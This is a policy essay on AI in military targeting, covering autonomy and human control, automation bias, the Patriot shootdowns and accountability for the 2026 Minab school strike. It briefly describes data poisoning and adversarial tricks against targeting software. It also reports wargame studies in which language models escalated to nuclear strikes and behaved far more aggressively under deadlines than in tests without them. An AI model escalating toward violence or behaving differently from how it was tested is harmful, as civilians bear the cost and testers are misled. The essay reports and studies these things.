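DiNapoli's moral argument supports a stricter rule than the one he proposes. If people had designed and tested the drone in this example thoroughly, it could meet his definition of meaningful human control and still fire a block too early.

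A more basic reply is that human judgement in war is often terrible. In 1968, US soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai at close range, where they could see whom they were killing. Much killing is also already remote. Artillery crews, for example, rarely see the people they hit. DiNapoli cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people were less willing to give what they believed were electric shocks when the victim was nearby. The experiments suggest that distance makes cruelty easier, but that is also an argument against bombing from 10,000 feet.

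The two sides disagree most sharply about a weapon that may not exist yet, one that reliably kills fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Anyone who holds the moral view absolutely would have to accept the extra deaths that come from refusing to use it, while anyone who cares only about results would have to accept a machine choosing which people die. Nobody has to make this choice today, because there is no public evidence that any weapon is that accurate in a populated area. The moral argument has little force against a Phalanx gun shooting at a missile, because the target is not a person.

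### Deception, bad data and jamming

The security argument for keeping a person in each decision is about winning wars as well as ethics. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* contrasts modern AI with older systems such as Patriot, whose engineers wrote explicit rules and could trace why a given input produced a given output. A machine-learning model instead learns from examples and may fail without warning when conditions differ from them.

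Maven had this problem early in the war in Ukraine. Its image-recognition software had been trained mainly on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan, so it was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until satellite images of the country were added to the training data. Engineers could correct the problem in Maven, but a weapon with the same problem might attack the wrong things before anyone noticed.

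An enemy can also cause failures deliberately. In *data poisoning*, an attacker alters the training examples, perhaps so that the model consistently labels one type of civilian vehicle as military. The fault is hard to see because the model is working as it was trained to. An attacker can also change the object in front of the sensor. Researchers have put pieces of tape on a stop sign and made an image-recognition system classify it, with high confidence, as a speed limit sign, a mistake no human driver would make.

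A pattern that fools one drone will probably fool every drone with the same software, while a decoy that fools one pilot may not fool the next, although CSIS found that software can identify some decoys that fool people. Keeping a person in the decision is a useful defence if that person sees the original image, but a poor one against poisoned data if they see only an icon marked "enemy truck", because they then get the same false label as the weapon.

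Jamming adds to the danger because nobody can correct a drone's mistakes once its link is lost. ARI notes this problem, although it calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. An enemy that can both jam the link and fool the sensor could cut the drone off from its supervisor, then trick it into attacking a target the enemy chose.

ARI wants Congress to require that a person get at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. ARI also wants suppliers to document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before they can win a contract.

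The five-second figure rests partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand a traffic scene. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to understand a situation even minimally, and their understanding improves until about seven. But deciding whether to kill someone is harder than noticing a car. ARI also writes that Patriot crews with ten seconds or less had no real chance to override the machine, which makes five seconds look too short. It calls the limit a minimum, not a guarantee, and a commander could comply with it and still leave an operator too little time to think.

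### When both sides delegate

In Watson's example, software moves missile defences after detecting unusual fleet movements. The strategic argument supposes that the opposing force is automated too. Its software classifies the repositioning of the defences as preparation for an attack and puts its own launchers on alert, which the first system treats as confirmation of its warning. Nobody approved this sequence, even if people approved every rule in both systems. If each step takes seconds, leaders may find out only after the shooting starts.

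*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a related danger within a single force. If the system that recommended a strike also supplies the data for judging the strike's results, commanders may believe their plan is working because the software's account is consistent. They could then take further action based on a false picture.

The likelihood of such a spiral depends on what the systems are allowed to do. Software that can move forces, jam radars or attack launchers could start a war in many more ways than a gun that only shoots at objects approaching a ship. Human leaders also misread their enemies, and automation could help them by giving earlier warning. But when a human mistake unfolds slowly, leaders have time to call the other side.

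### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested part of this argument by letting language models play the leaders of countries. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five models each controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. All five escalated at first, and a few runs included nuclear strikes. A 2025 follow-up had similar results with 12 newer models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

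Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried to reduce escalation. They repeated the 2024 game's neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, running each version ten times. Each action in the game has a score, from minus 2 for peace talks and similar steps to 60 for nuclear escalation. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, reduced the average score from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the average to 2.76, 57 per cent below the original 6.37, and eliminated nuclear actions.

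Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that a model that behaves badly in one setup can behave better in another. However, the countries in the game still escalated over the 14 days, even with the better prompt. Their average escalation score on the last day was 6.5 with that prompt and 11.1 without it. The researchers did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, so the game cannot show whether restraint held them back.

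Two larger studies followed in 2026. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only that player was told.

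Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, but that figure includes alerts and posturing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated already extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

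GPT-5.2 changed the most, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of different scenarios, so other details may have contributed. Even so, a tester who saw only the games without a deadline would have thought the model was much more restrained than it was.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI (2026) got a very different result in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, when they gave eight models 151 written scenarios, about half of them on escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, though the models threatened nuclear force in 8 to 22 per cent.

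Both studies included GPT-5.2, so a difference in models cannot fully explain the gap. A game also offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question does, but a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in only about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, roughly the average length in Payne's study. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game itself, in which threats built up over time, rivals responded and one side had to lose.

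The benchmark's most worrying result is that models gave inconsistent answers. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and in 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency is a problem for DiNapoli's view that testing can provide enough understanding for control. He points out that Johannes Kepler could describe how the planets move before anyone could explain why. But Kepler succeeded because planets repeat their orbits, and testers can learn much less from a model that changes its answer to the same question.

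None of these studies can estimate the chance of a real war. The models had no staff, allies or intelligence services, and the Pentagon does not propose to let a chatbot launch missiles. A military version with different instructions could behave better or worse. Jensen and colleagues had no human players for comparison and did not designate any answer as correct. They cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts, but one comparison cannot establish a general difference between models and experts.

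The studies are better evidence about the risks of AI advice. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A president who approves every launch could still be choosing from options that a language model helped write.

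## Whether a supervising person can catch the system's mistakes

A president choosing between options that a language model helped write, like an officer reading a machine's target list, has to notice when something is wrong. The Pentagon gives up little by moving from human approval to human monitoring if people reliably catch errors while monitoring. But if people miss most errors even when nothing can happen without their approval, requiring approval may protect civilians hardly better than monitoring does.

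### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that it takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that software has labelled a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert.

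People make these errors partly because checking takes effort and rarely turns up a mistake when the machine is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Making a system more accurate can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

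Loss of attention is a bigger problem for monitoring than for approval. Someone who approves targets has to make a decision about each one, while a monitor may do nothing for hours and then have to act within seconds. If a system takes 100 actions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, its supervisor has a mistake to catch about once every ten days. Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent more than 35 years working on air defence systems, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are very poor at this kind of work, and that operators who rarely control a system themselves notice problems later and take longer to step in.

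Time pressure makes both problems worse. ARI cites research from 2004 showing that operators in a hurry examine a system's recommendations less and accept them more often. Time pressure also affects people who only receive advice. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists speed as one of three ways decision-support software changes human judgement, because software that produces and ranks targets quickly leaves people less time for each.

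But people can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. So a supervisor who overrides the machine more often is not always safer.

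### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failure of supervision in a US weapon involved the Patriot air defence system. Patriot has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, and a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only after an operator authorises it.

Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and a radar track is much easier to misread. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. It reversed that instruction after using the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on the mode.

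During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the unit to fire in self-defence. According to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds to respond.

As a safeguard, commanders then had units put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

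The second shootdown happened with this safeguard in place. Radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18, and the pilot was killed. The tactical director either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure.

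This case suggests that requiring a human step is not enough. No launcher could fire until a person gave an order, and the person who gave it did not realise what it would do. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He counts only 11 Patriot engagements in the invasion, including the two shootdowns.

The Army afterwards accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees to question how the system had classified a track. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not substantially longer and that similar mistakes still happened in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. That assessment is nearly ten years old, and Patriot's software differs from modern AI. The human failures, though, came from misplaced trust and poor preparation, which newer software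 alone does not fix.

Hawley still accepts automatic defence against large missile salvos, and warns that crews can trust a system too little as well as too much.

### Cadets and the aircraft test

The closest recent experiment had more hopeful results. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, each judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds per aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Kahn and colleagues chose at random whether the advice was correct, and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

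The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Like the cadets, they had been to university, and none was over 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those totals include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

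Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that distrust was more common than excessive trust. This result is doubtful. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or roughly 258, and the researchers count 229 rejections of correct advice. If that count were right, cadets would have rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten, although they had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly on their own. The count probably includes many cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

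The description of the adviser's testing affected the cadets more than whether the adviser was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The rates were 6.5 per cent for AI advisers and 6.1 per cent for human ones. The public responded about equally to both descriptions of testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets base their trust on evidence of reliability, as the academy tries to teach them to do.

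The study is good evidence that automation bias varies, but much weaker evidence that officers would catch errors in a war. The cadets took a survey with a median length of 12 minutes, for a small amount of course credit, and had no chance to grow bored or come to rely on a system that had been right for weeks. The researchers could not measure errors of omission, which matter most for a person on the loop. They also cannot show that training caused the difference, since West Point selects its students and the groups took the test three years apart. One of the researchers, Michael Horowitz, worked on Directive 3000.09, which gives him some stake in whether human judgement works.

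Knowledge of AI may help a supervisor, but the benefit may not grow steadily with knowledge. In an earlier study of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. An officer given a short introduction to AI could therefore trust it more than an officer given none.

### What officials have disclosed about Iran

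Officials confirm that AI helped plan the 2026 strikes on Iran but have said little about what each tool did. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data but did not name any, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) gives a fuller list of tasks: combining intelligence, helping to rank targets, and building strike packages (the sets of forces that carry out an attack).

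Maven was the main platform. The military reportedly also used Claude, even though President Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) attributes this to the Wall Street Journal.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cooper called the assault nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government. Just Security reported that the first day's total was ten times what the military could process before it had Maven. By mid-April, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee in May that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours, and that it had more than 50,000 users (Stanley, 2026).

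Cooper wrote on X in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to CSET. His post did not specify what those people check or for how long. House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask about the strike on a school in Minab and whether people review AI output "and at what point", Common Dreams reports. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the number of reviewers, the time they spent or the share of proposed targets they rejected.

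The share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected would be especially useful for judging whether they were checking. Reviewers who refused 80 of 1,000 targets were probably checking, but if they refused none, either the list was perfect or they were approving whatever they saw.

Witnesses at a hearing in Congress on 16 September said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions AI has helped to make, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch.

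Two of the witnesses' organisations had already taken positions. In June, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules. The Carnegie Endowment's Steven Feldstein was less categorical in May, writing in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War* (2026) that the scale of AI-enabled conflict would test the limits of protecting civilians.

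The Patriot case supports the witnesses' general point because it shows that a person can give approval without controlling the outcome. Showing that this happened in Iran would require data on how long people spent on each review and how often they refused approval. The Pentagon has records that might contain this data, but none of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon.

### The disputed 20 seconds

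The best-known claim about rushed approval comes from +972 Magazine, which reported in April 2024 that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant in Gaza. At that speed, one officer could approve 1,000 names in under six hours. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that favours military restraint, describes the approvals as a few seconds of "rubber-stamping".

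Kahn and colleagues think the claim is probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. More time would be the remedy if officers had only seconds, but if commanders accepted a low level of confidence, an officer could spend an hour on each name and still approve wrong ones because the rules allowed it.

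The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how much checking had already been done. Twenty seconds might be enough to approve a file that two analysts had spent a day reviewing, but it would be far too little if nobody else had looked at it.

### How many errors get through

A thousand targets in 24 hours, the tempo in Iran, is one every 86 seconds. If 20 reviewers worked round the clock and divided the targets between them, each target would get roughly 29 minutes of one reviewer's time. Twenty, the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting team with Maven, is only an example. With 200 reviewers, each target would get almost five hours.

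None of these figures measures the time anyone actually spent reviewing targets. Staffs prepare many targets well before a war, so much of the review for the first day probably happened earlier. The later pace fits this explanation, since US forces took three more days to hit the next 1,000 targets, or about one every four minutes.

Preparing targets early gives people more time, but the information can go out of date. Opinio Juris argues that the danger comes partly from workflows that rely on incomplete or badly maintained data, not only from AI errors. A building that analysts correctly identified as a barracks three years ago may now be a clinic. A reviewer who checks the file against the same outdated database won't catch the mistake.

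The number of mistakes that get past human review depends on three quantities:

missed errors = targets × error rate × (1 − share caught)

If 5 per cent of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, they miss ten of the 50 wrong targets. The table shows how the result changes with different quantities. Its error rates and catch rates are illustrative because the real ones are not public.

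| Proposed targets | Error rate | Share of errors caught | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 80% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 50% | 50 |

The second and fourth rows have the same result because, although better software has cut the error rate by more than half, reviewers who have learned to trust it catch fewer of the mistakes. The first and last rows show the effect of volume. Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies military lawyers, told Angelo that AI multiplies error "by orders of magnitude". If the error rate and the quality of review stay the same, ten times as many targets produce ten times as many mistakes, which is one order of magnitude. A larger increase at that volume would require worse software or worse checking.

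Striking more targets each week would not necessarily kill more civilians over a whole war. If AI only lets a force hit in one week what it would otherwise have hit in ten, the total number of mistakes could stay the same. The total would rise if commanders used the extra capacity to attack targets they would once have left alone, or if the faster pace kept people from learning from early mistakes before the next strikes.

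The West Point results do not show what share of the system's mistakes a supervising officer would catch. Cadets resisted about 92 per cent of the AI's wrong advice, but they could see everything they needed to check it, while an officer looking at an icon on a map often lacks that information.

### Helping people notice

Designs that make people verify an AI's output for themselves work best against automation bias, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite. The review covers work with AI in general, and there is little direct evidence about military targeting.

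One such design would have analysts judge an image before they see the AI's label and stated confidence. The West Point experiment gives a reason to hold back the confidence. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, although the researchers had made its advice no more likely to be right. In real use, a confidence figure may reflect accuracy, so delaying it makes more sense than hiding it altogether. The experiment does not show whether judging first reduces mistakes, because every participant judged first, though doing so may be one reason the cadets did well.

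It is also harder to withhold the program's judgment until an analyst has formed their own when the program chose which images to send. The analyst knows that the program flagged each image, unless staff mix in images it passed over. Staff could also plant known mistakes, as airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans. This would keep reviewers alert and measure the share of errors they catch. The planted cases would have to be impossible to confuse with real orders.

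Requiring officers to write down their reasons for approving a target would force them to look at the evidence. Two minutes of writing for each of 1,000 targets comes to about 33 hours, or less than two hours for each of 20 reviewers, so the time required is not a serious objection. The greater risk is that busy officers would paste in the same sentence every time. Neither the cadet experiment nor Hawley's work with Patriot crews tested written reasons.

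Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, would reject AI methods that cannot justify their choice of target, because commanders must answer for whether a strike is lawful. But Romeo and Conti warn in their review that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow. A fluent explanation for choosing the wrong target might make the mistake harder to spot.

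Separating the people who find targets from those who approve strikes removes one source of bias, since analysts may become attached to targets they have spent days developing. The evidence from Patriot is mixed. The standby safeguard gave a person at battalion headquarters a separate say in firing, and it failed. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. The units shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they also launched no more missiles, and Hawley notes that, luckily, no more ballistic missiles arrived. He considers the arrangement impractical against such missiles because there is often too little time to ask for approval.

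A second reviewer helps most when that person has different information from the first. If two reviewers each independently catch 80 per cent of the 50 wrong targets in the earlier example, only two get through. If both rely on the same outdated record, the second may catch none of the ten that the first missed.

Hawley puts more weight on training, especially on difficult cases where the system is wrong. Before 2003, Patriot crews mostly practised set drills, which he argues left them no better than the software at handling unusual situations. Training on difficult cases would suit people who approve targets better than people who watch for rare faults. Hawley doubts that any amount of training can make people reliable monitors, and calls it unreasonable in many respects to expect this.

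Crifasi wants doctrine to specify the points in the targeting process where a person must intervene. This would stop software from carrying a decision through several steps before anyone looked at it, but it would not ensure that the person looked carefully. Crifasi calls his arrangement "human-on-the-loop", but he also wants commanders to be the final arbiters of lethal force, which sounds more like a human in the loop. Doctrine would have to state more clearly whether the system waits for human approval.

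All of these measures need people with time to do them. At a Senate hearing, Senator Mark Kelly said to Cooper that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*. These specialists may not review every target, but part of their job is to help prevent mistakes that a hurried reviewer would miss.

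## Who answers when an AI-assisted strike goes wrong

However well the Pentagon trains its reviewers, they will miss some mistakes, and some of those will kill people. Opponents of delegation argue that if software made the decision, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Supporters reply that a commander chose to use the software and a government fielded it, so both must answer for the result.

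The US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is a useful test of both positions. There is no public evidence that AI caused it. As far as outsiders can tell, people made the important errors, yet by early December the government did not appear to have publicly held anyone responsible.

### The strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been part of the base until more than a decade ago. When staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they phoned parents to collect their children early, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some pupils were still waiting when the explosions came. Amnesty International (2026) reports that the provincial governor said this was at 10:45, about an hour after the war began. Several munitions hit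 at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

Counts of the dead differ:

- Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. It puts the total between 157 and 168, the Associated Press reports.
- Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to the Associated Press. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, gives the state media figure as 168 children and 14 adults.
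- Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).
- In a July letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published, 25 Democratic senators cited reports of about 120 children and at least 175 people in total.
- Other American outlets have given totals of at least 165 (OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026)), about 180 (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)) and more than 150 (The Intercept (2026)).

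The Airwars count is the best documented because it lists every person by name. It also suggests that the figure of 168 covers everyone killed, not only children.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The mistake was years old when the war began. In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, according to press reports summarised in the senators' letter. But the analyst entered the note in a tool that wasn't linked to the database staff use to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

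The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes that database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entries. Its replacement is years behind schedule. Commanders can order "target vetting", an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether they ordered it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

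Anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders, rushing to supply targets, bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. The alerts appeared in the software staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The official findings remain unpublished. Outdated data alone could explain an honest mistake, but if the sources are right, someone went ahead despite seeing a warning.

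A former Pentagon official blamed the strike partly on cuts to staff who work to reduce civilian harm. The Intercept reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office Congress created in 2022, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work updating the no-strike lists. The cuts may help explain why no one caught the error before the strike, but they cannot explain why the target database was wrong, since the analyst's note dates from 2019.

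### The evidence on AI

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven helped choose targets and weapons in the Iran campaign. So Maven plausibly displayed or ranked the Minab compound, but no public evidence shows that it did.

The available evidence points to human error. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and The Washington Post (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the compound would have been a deliberate target, on a list the military had compiled over decades, while AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. All of this reporting came before investigators submitted their findings, and officials who had championed AI would have had a reason to play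 down its role.

Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this error. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. This is a fair point about software set up to compare old and new images or search the internet, but a program that read only the official database would have repeated the mistake. Investigators would need to find out whether any program ranked the compound, summarised its file or handled the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed.

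### An investigation without a published result

Within a week of the strike, analysts had finished the first two stages of a damage assessment, which indicated that US forces had hit the school. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation led by an unnamed general from outside Central Command. Eight UN experts called for an independent investigation. The general submitted a report in April, and in May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end".

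Central Command still had the report in July. It had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) for the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation replaced this stage, but other sources said the two could have been done at the same time. President Trump told reporters in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence might have been the cause, but doubted there could be a conclusive report.

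Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported on 15 October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. As of early December, it appears not to have been published.

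The Defense Department accepted responsibility less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. A longer inquiry into the Minab strike is reasonable because the failures behind it go back years and involve several agencies, but that does not explain why the department would hold a nearly finished report until after an election.

### Four kinds of accountability

"Accountability" can mean a court convicting someone, a commander answering for subordinates, a government paying reparations, or the military disciplining its own people, and each requires different proof.

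*Criminal liability* depends on a person's state of mind. Human Rights Watch says that serious violations of the laws of war are war crimes when individuals commit them "deliberately or recklessly". An officer who believed that the whole compound was still a naval base did not deliberately attack a school. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so the bypassed warnings could matter a great deal. But an officer would not learn from a warning about an old file that children were in the building, and the warning means less if hundreds of other files carried the same one.

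Courts also differ in the state of mind that prosecutors must prove. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, which are harder to prove than recklessness, and neither the United States nor Iran is a member. The most realistic venue is a US court-martial, which could convict someone who did not intend to kill civilians because it can also try lesser offences such as dereliction of duty, for which negligence is enough.

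*Command responsibility* makes superiors liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Its main written source is Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, though it accepts the general principle. A prosecutor has to show three things:

- The superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
- The superior knew about the crime, or had information that should have revealed it.
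- The superior did not take feasible steps to prevent the crime or punish it.

A piece on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, presents these two articles as the legal basis for accountability over strikes that AI recommends. They would apply if, for example, a colonel learned that staff were approving every name on a machine's list, even though the staff knew many were civilians, and let them continue. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate. A program cannot commit a crime or be punished, so its mistakes do not make a commander liable as a soldier's murders might. Any senior officers who bypassed the warnings about Iran would answer for their own decisions, under the ordinary criminal test.

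*State responsibility* requires that the conduct be attributable to the state and that it break an international obligation. Attribution is simple for a military strike because, under the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has joined, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. The main obligation here is to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch believes US forces failed to do so and that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

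A state can be held responsible without proof that any individual meant harm. This matters for Minab because the information was spread among different people. A commander who never saw the 2019 note can plead ignorance, but the United States as a whole had the note for seven years. A state that has broken the law must make reparation and investigate possible war crimes by its own forces.

Enforcement is the weakness. *The 11:30 Crime; the Minab Wound*, in which Iran's foreign ministry sets out the country's legal case, links the school to the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The ministry represents a party to the war, but the comparison is useful. Iran sued over the airliner at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without admitting liability. The suit relied partly on a 1955 US-Iran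 treaty that Washington has since ended, so a similar case would be harder to bring today.

*Internal discipline* has the lowest threshold. The military doesn't have to prove a crime to reprimand or remove people for neglecting their duties, and it can discipline analysts and database managers as well as those who approved the strike. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners relied on outdated maps and databases. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. After a US gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges.

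In such cases, however, the military is judging itself. The general who investigated the Minab strike came from outside Central Command, but Central Command received and kept the findings. The Intercept reports that the remaining staff of the Civilian Protection Center were not allowed to investigate the strike.

### Approving, monitoring or only activating

As far as anyone has reported, people approved the Minab strike. An inquiry would need different evidence if a person had only monitored the system or switched it on.

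| Kind of accountability | A person approves the strike | A person monitors and can stop it | A person only activates the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | What the approver knew about this target, and which doubts they ignored | Whether the monitor saw the danger, had time to act and chose not to | What the person knew about the system's likely mistakes in that place |
| Command responsibility | Whether the superior knew or should have known that approvers were committing crimes | Whether the superior knew or should have known that monitors were letting criminal attacks go ahead | Whether the superior knew or should have known that subordinates were criminally misusing the system |
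| State responsibility | Whether staff made all feasible checks before approval | Whether they made those checks, and whether anyone could cancel when civilians appeared | Whether earlier checks and limits were enough without later supervision |
| Internal discipline | Whether the approver followed the checking procedure | Whether the monitor was attentive and properly trained | Whether the person kept to the approved time, area and use |

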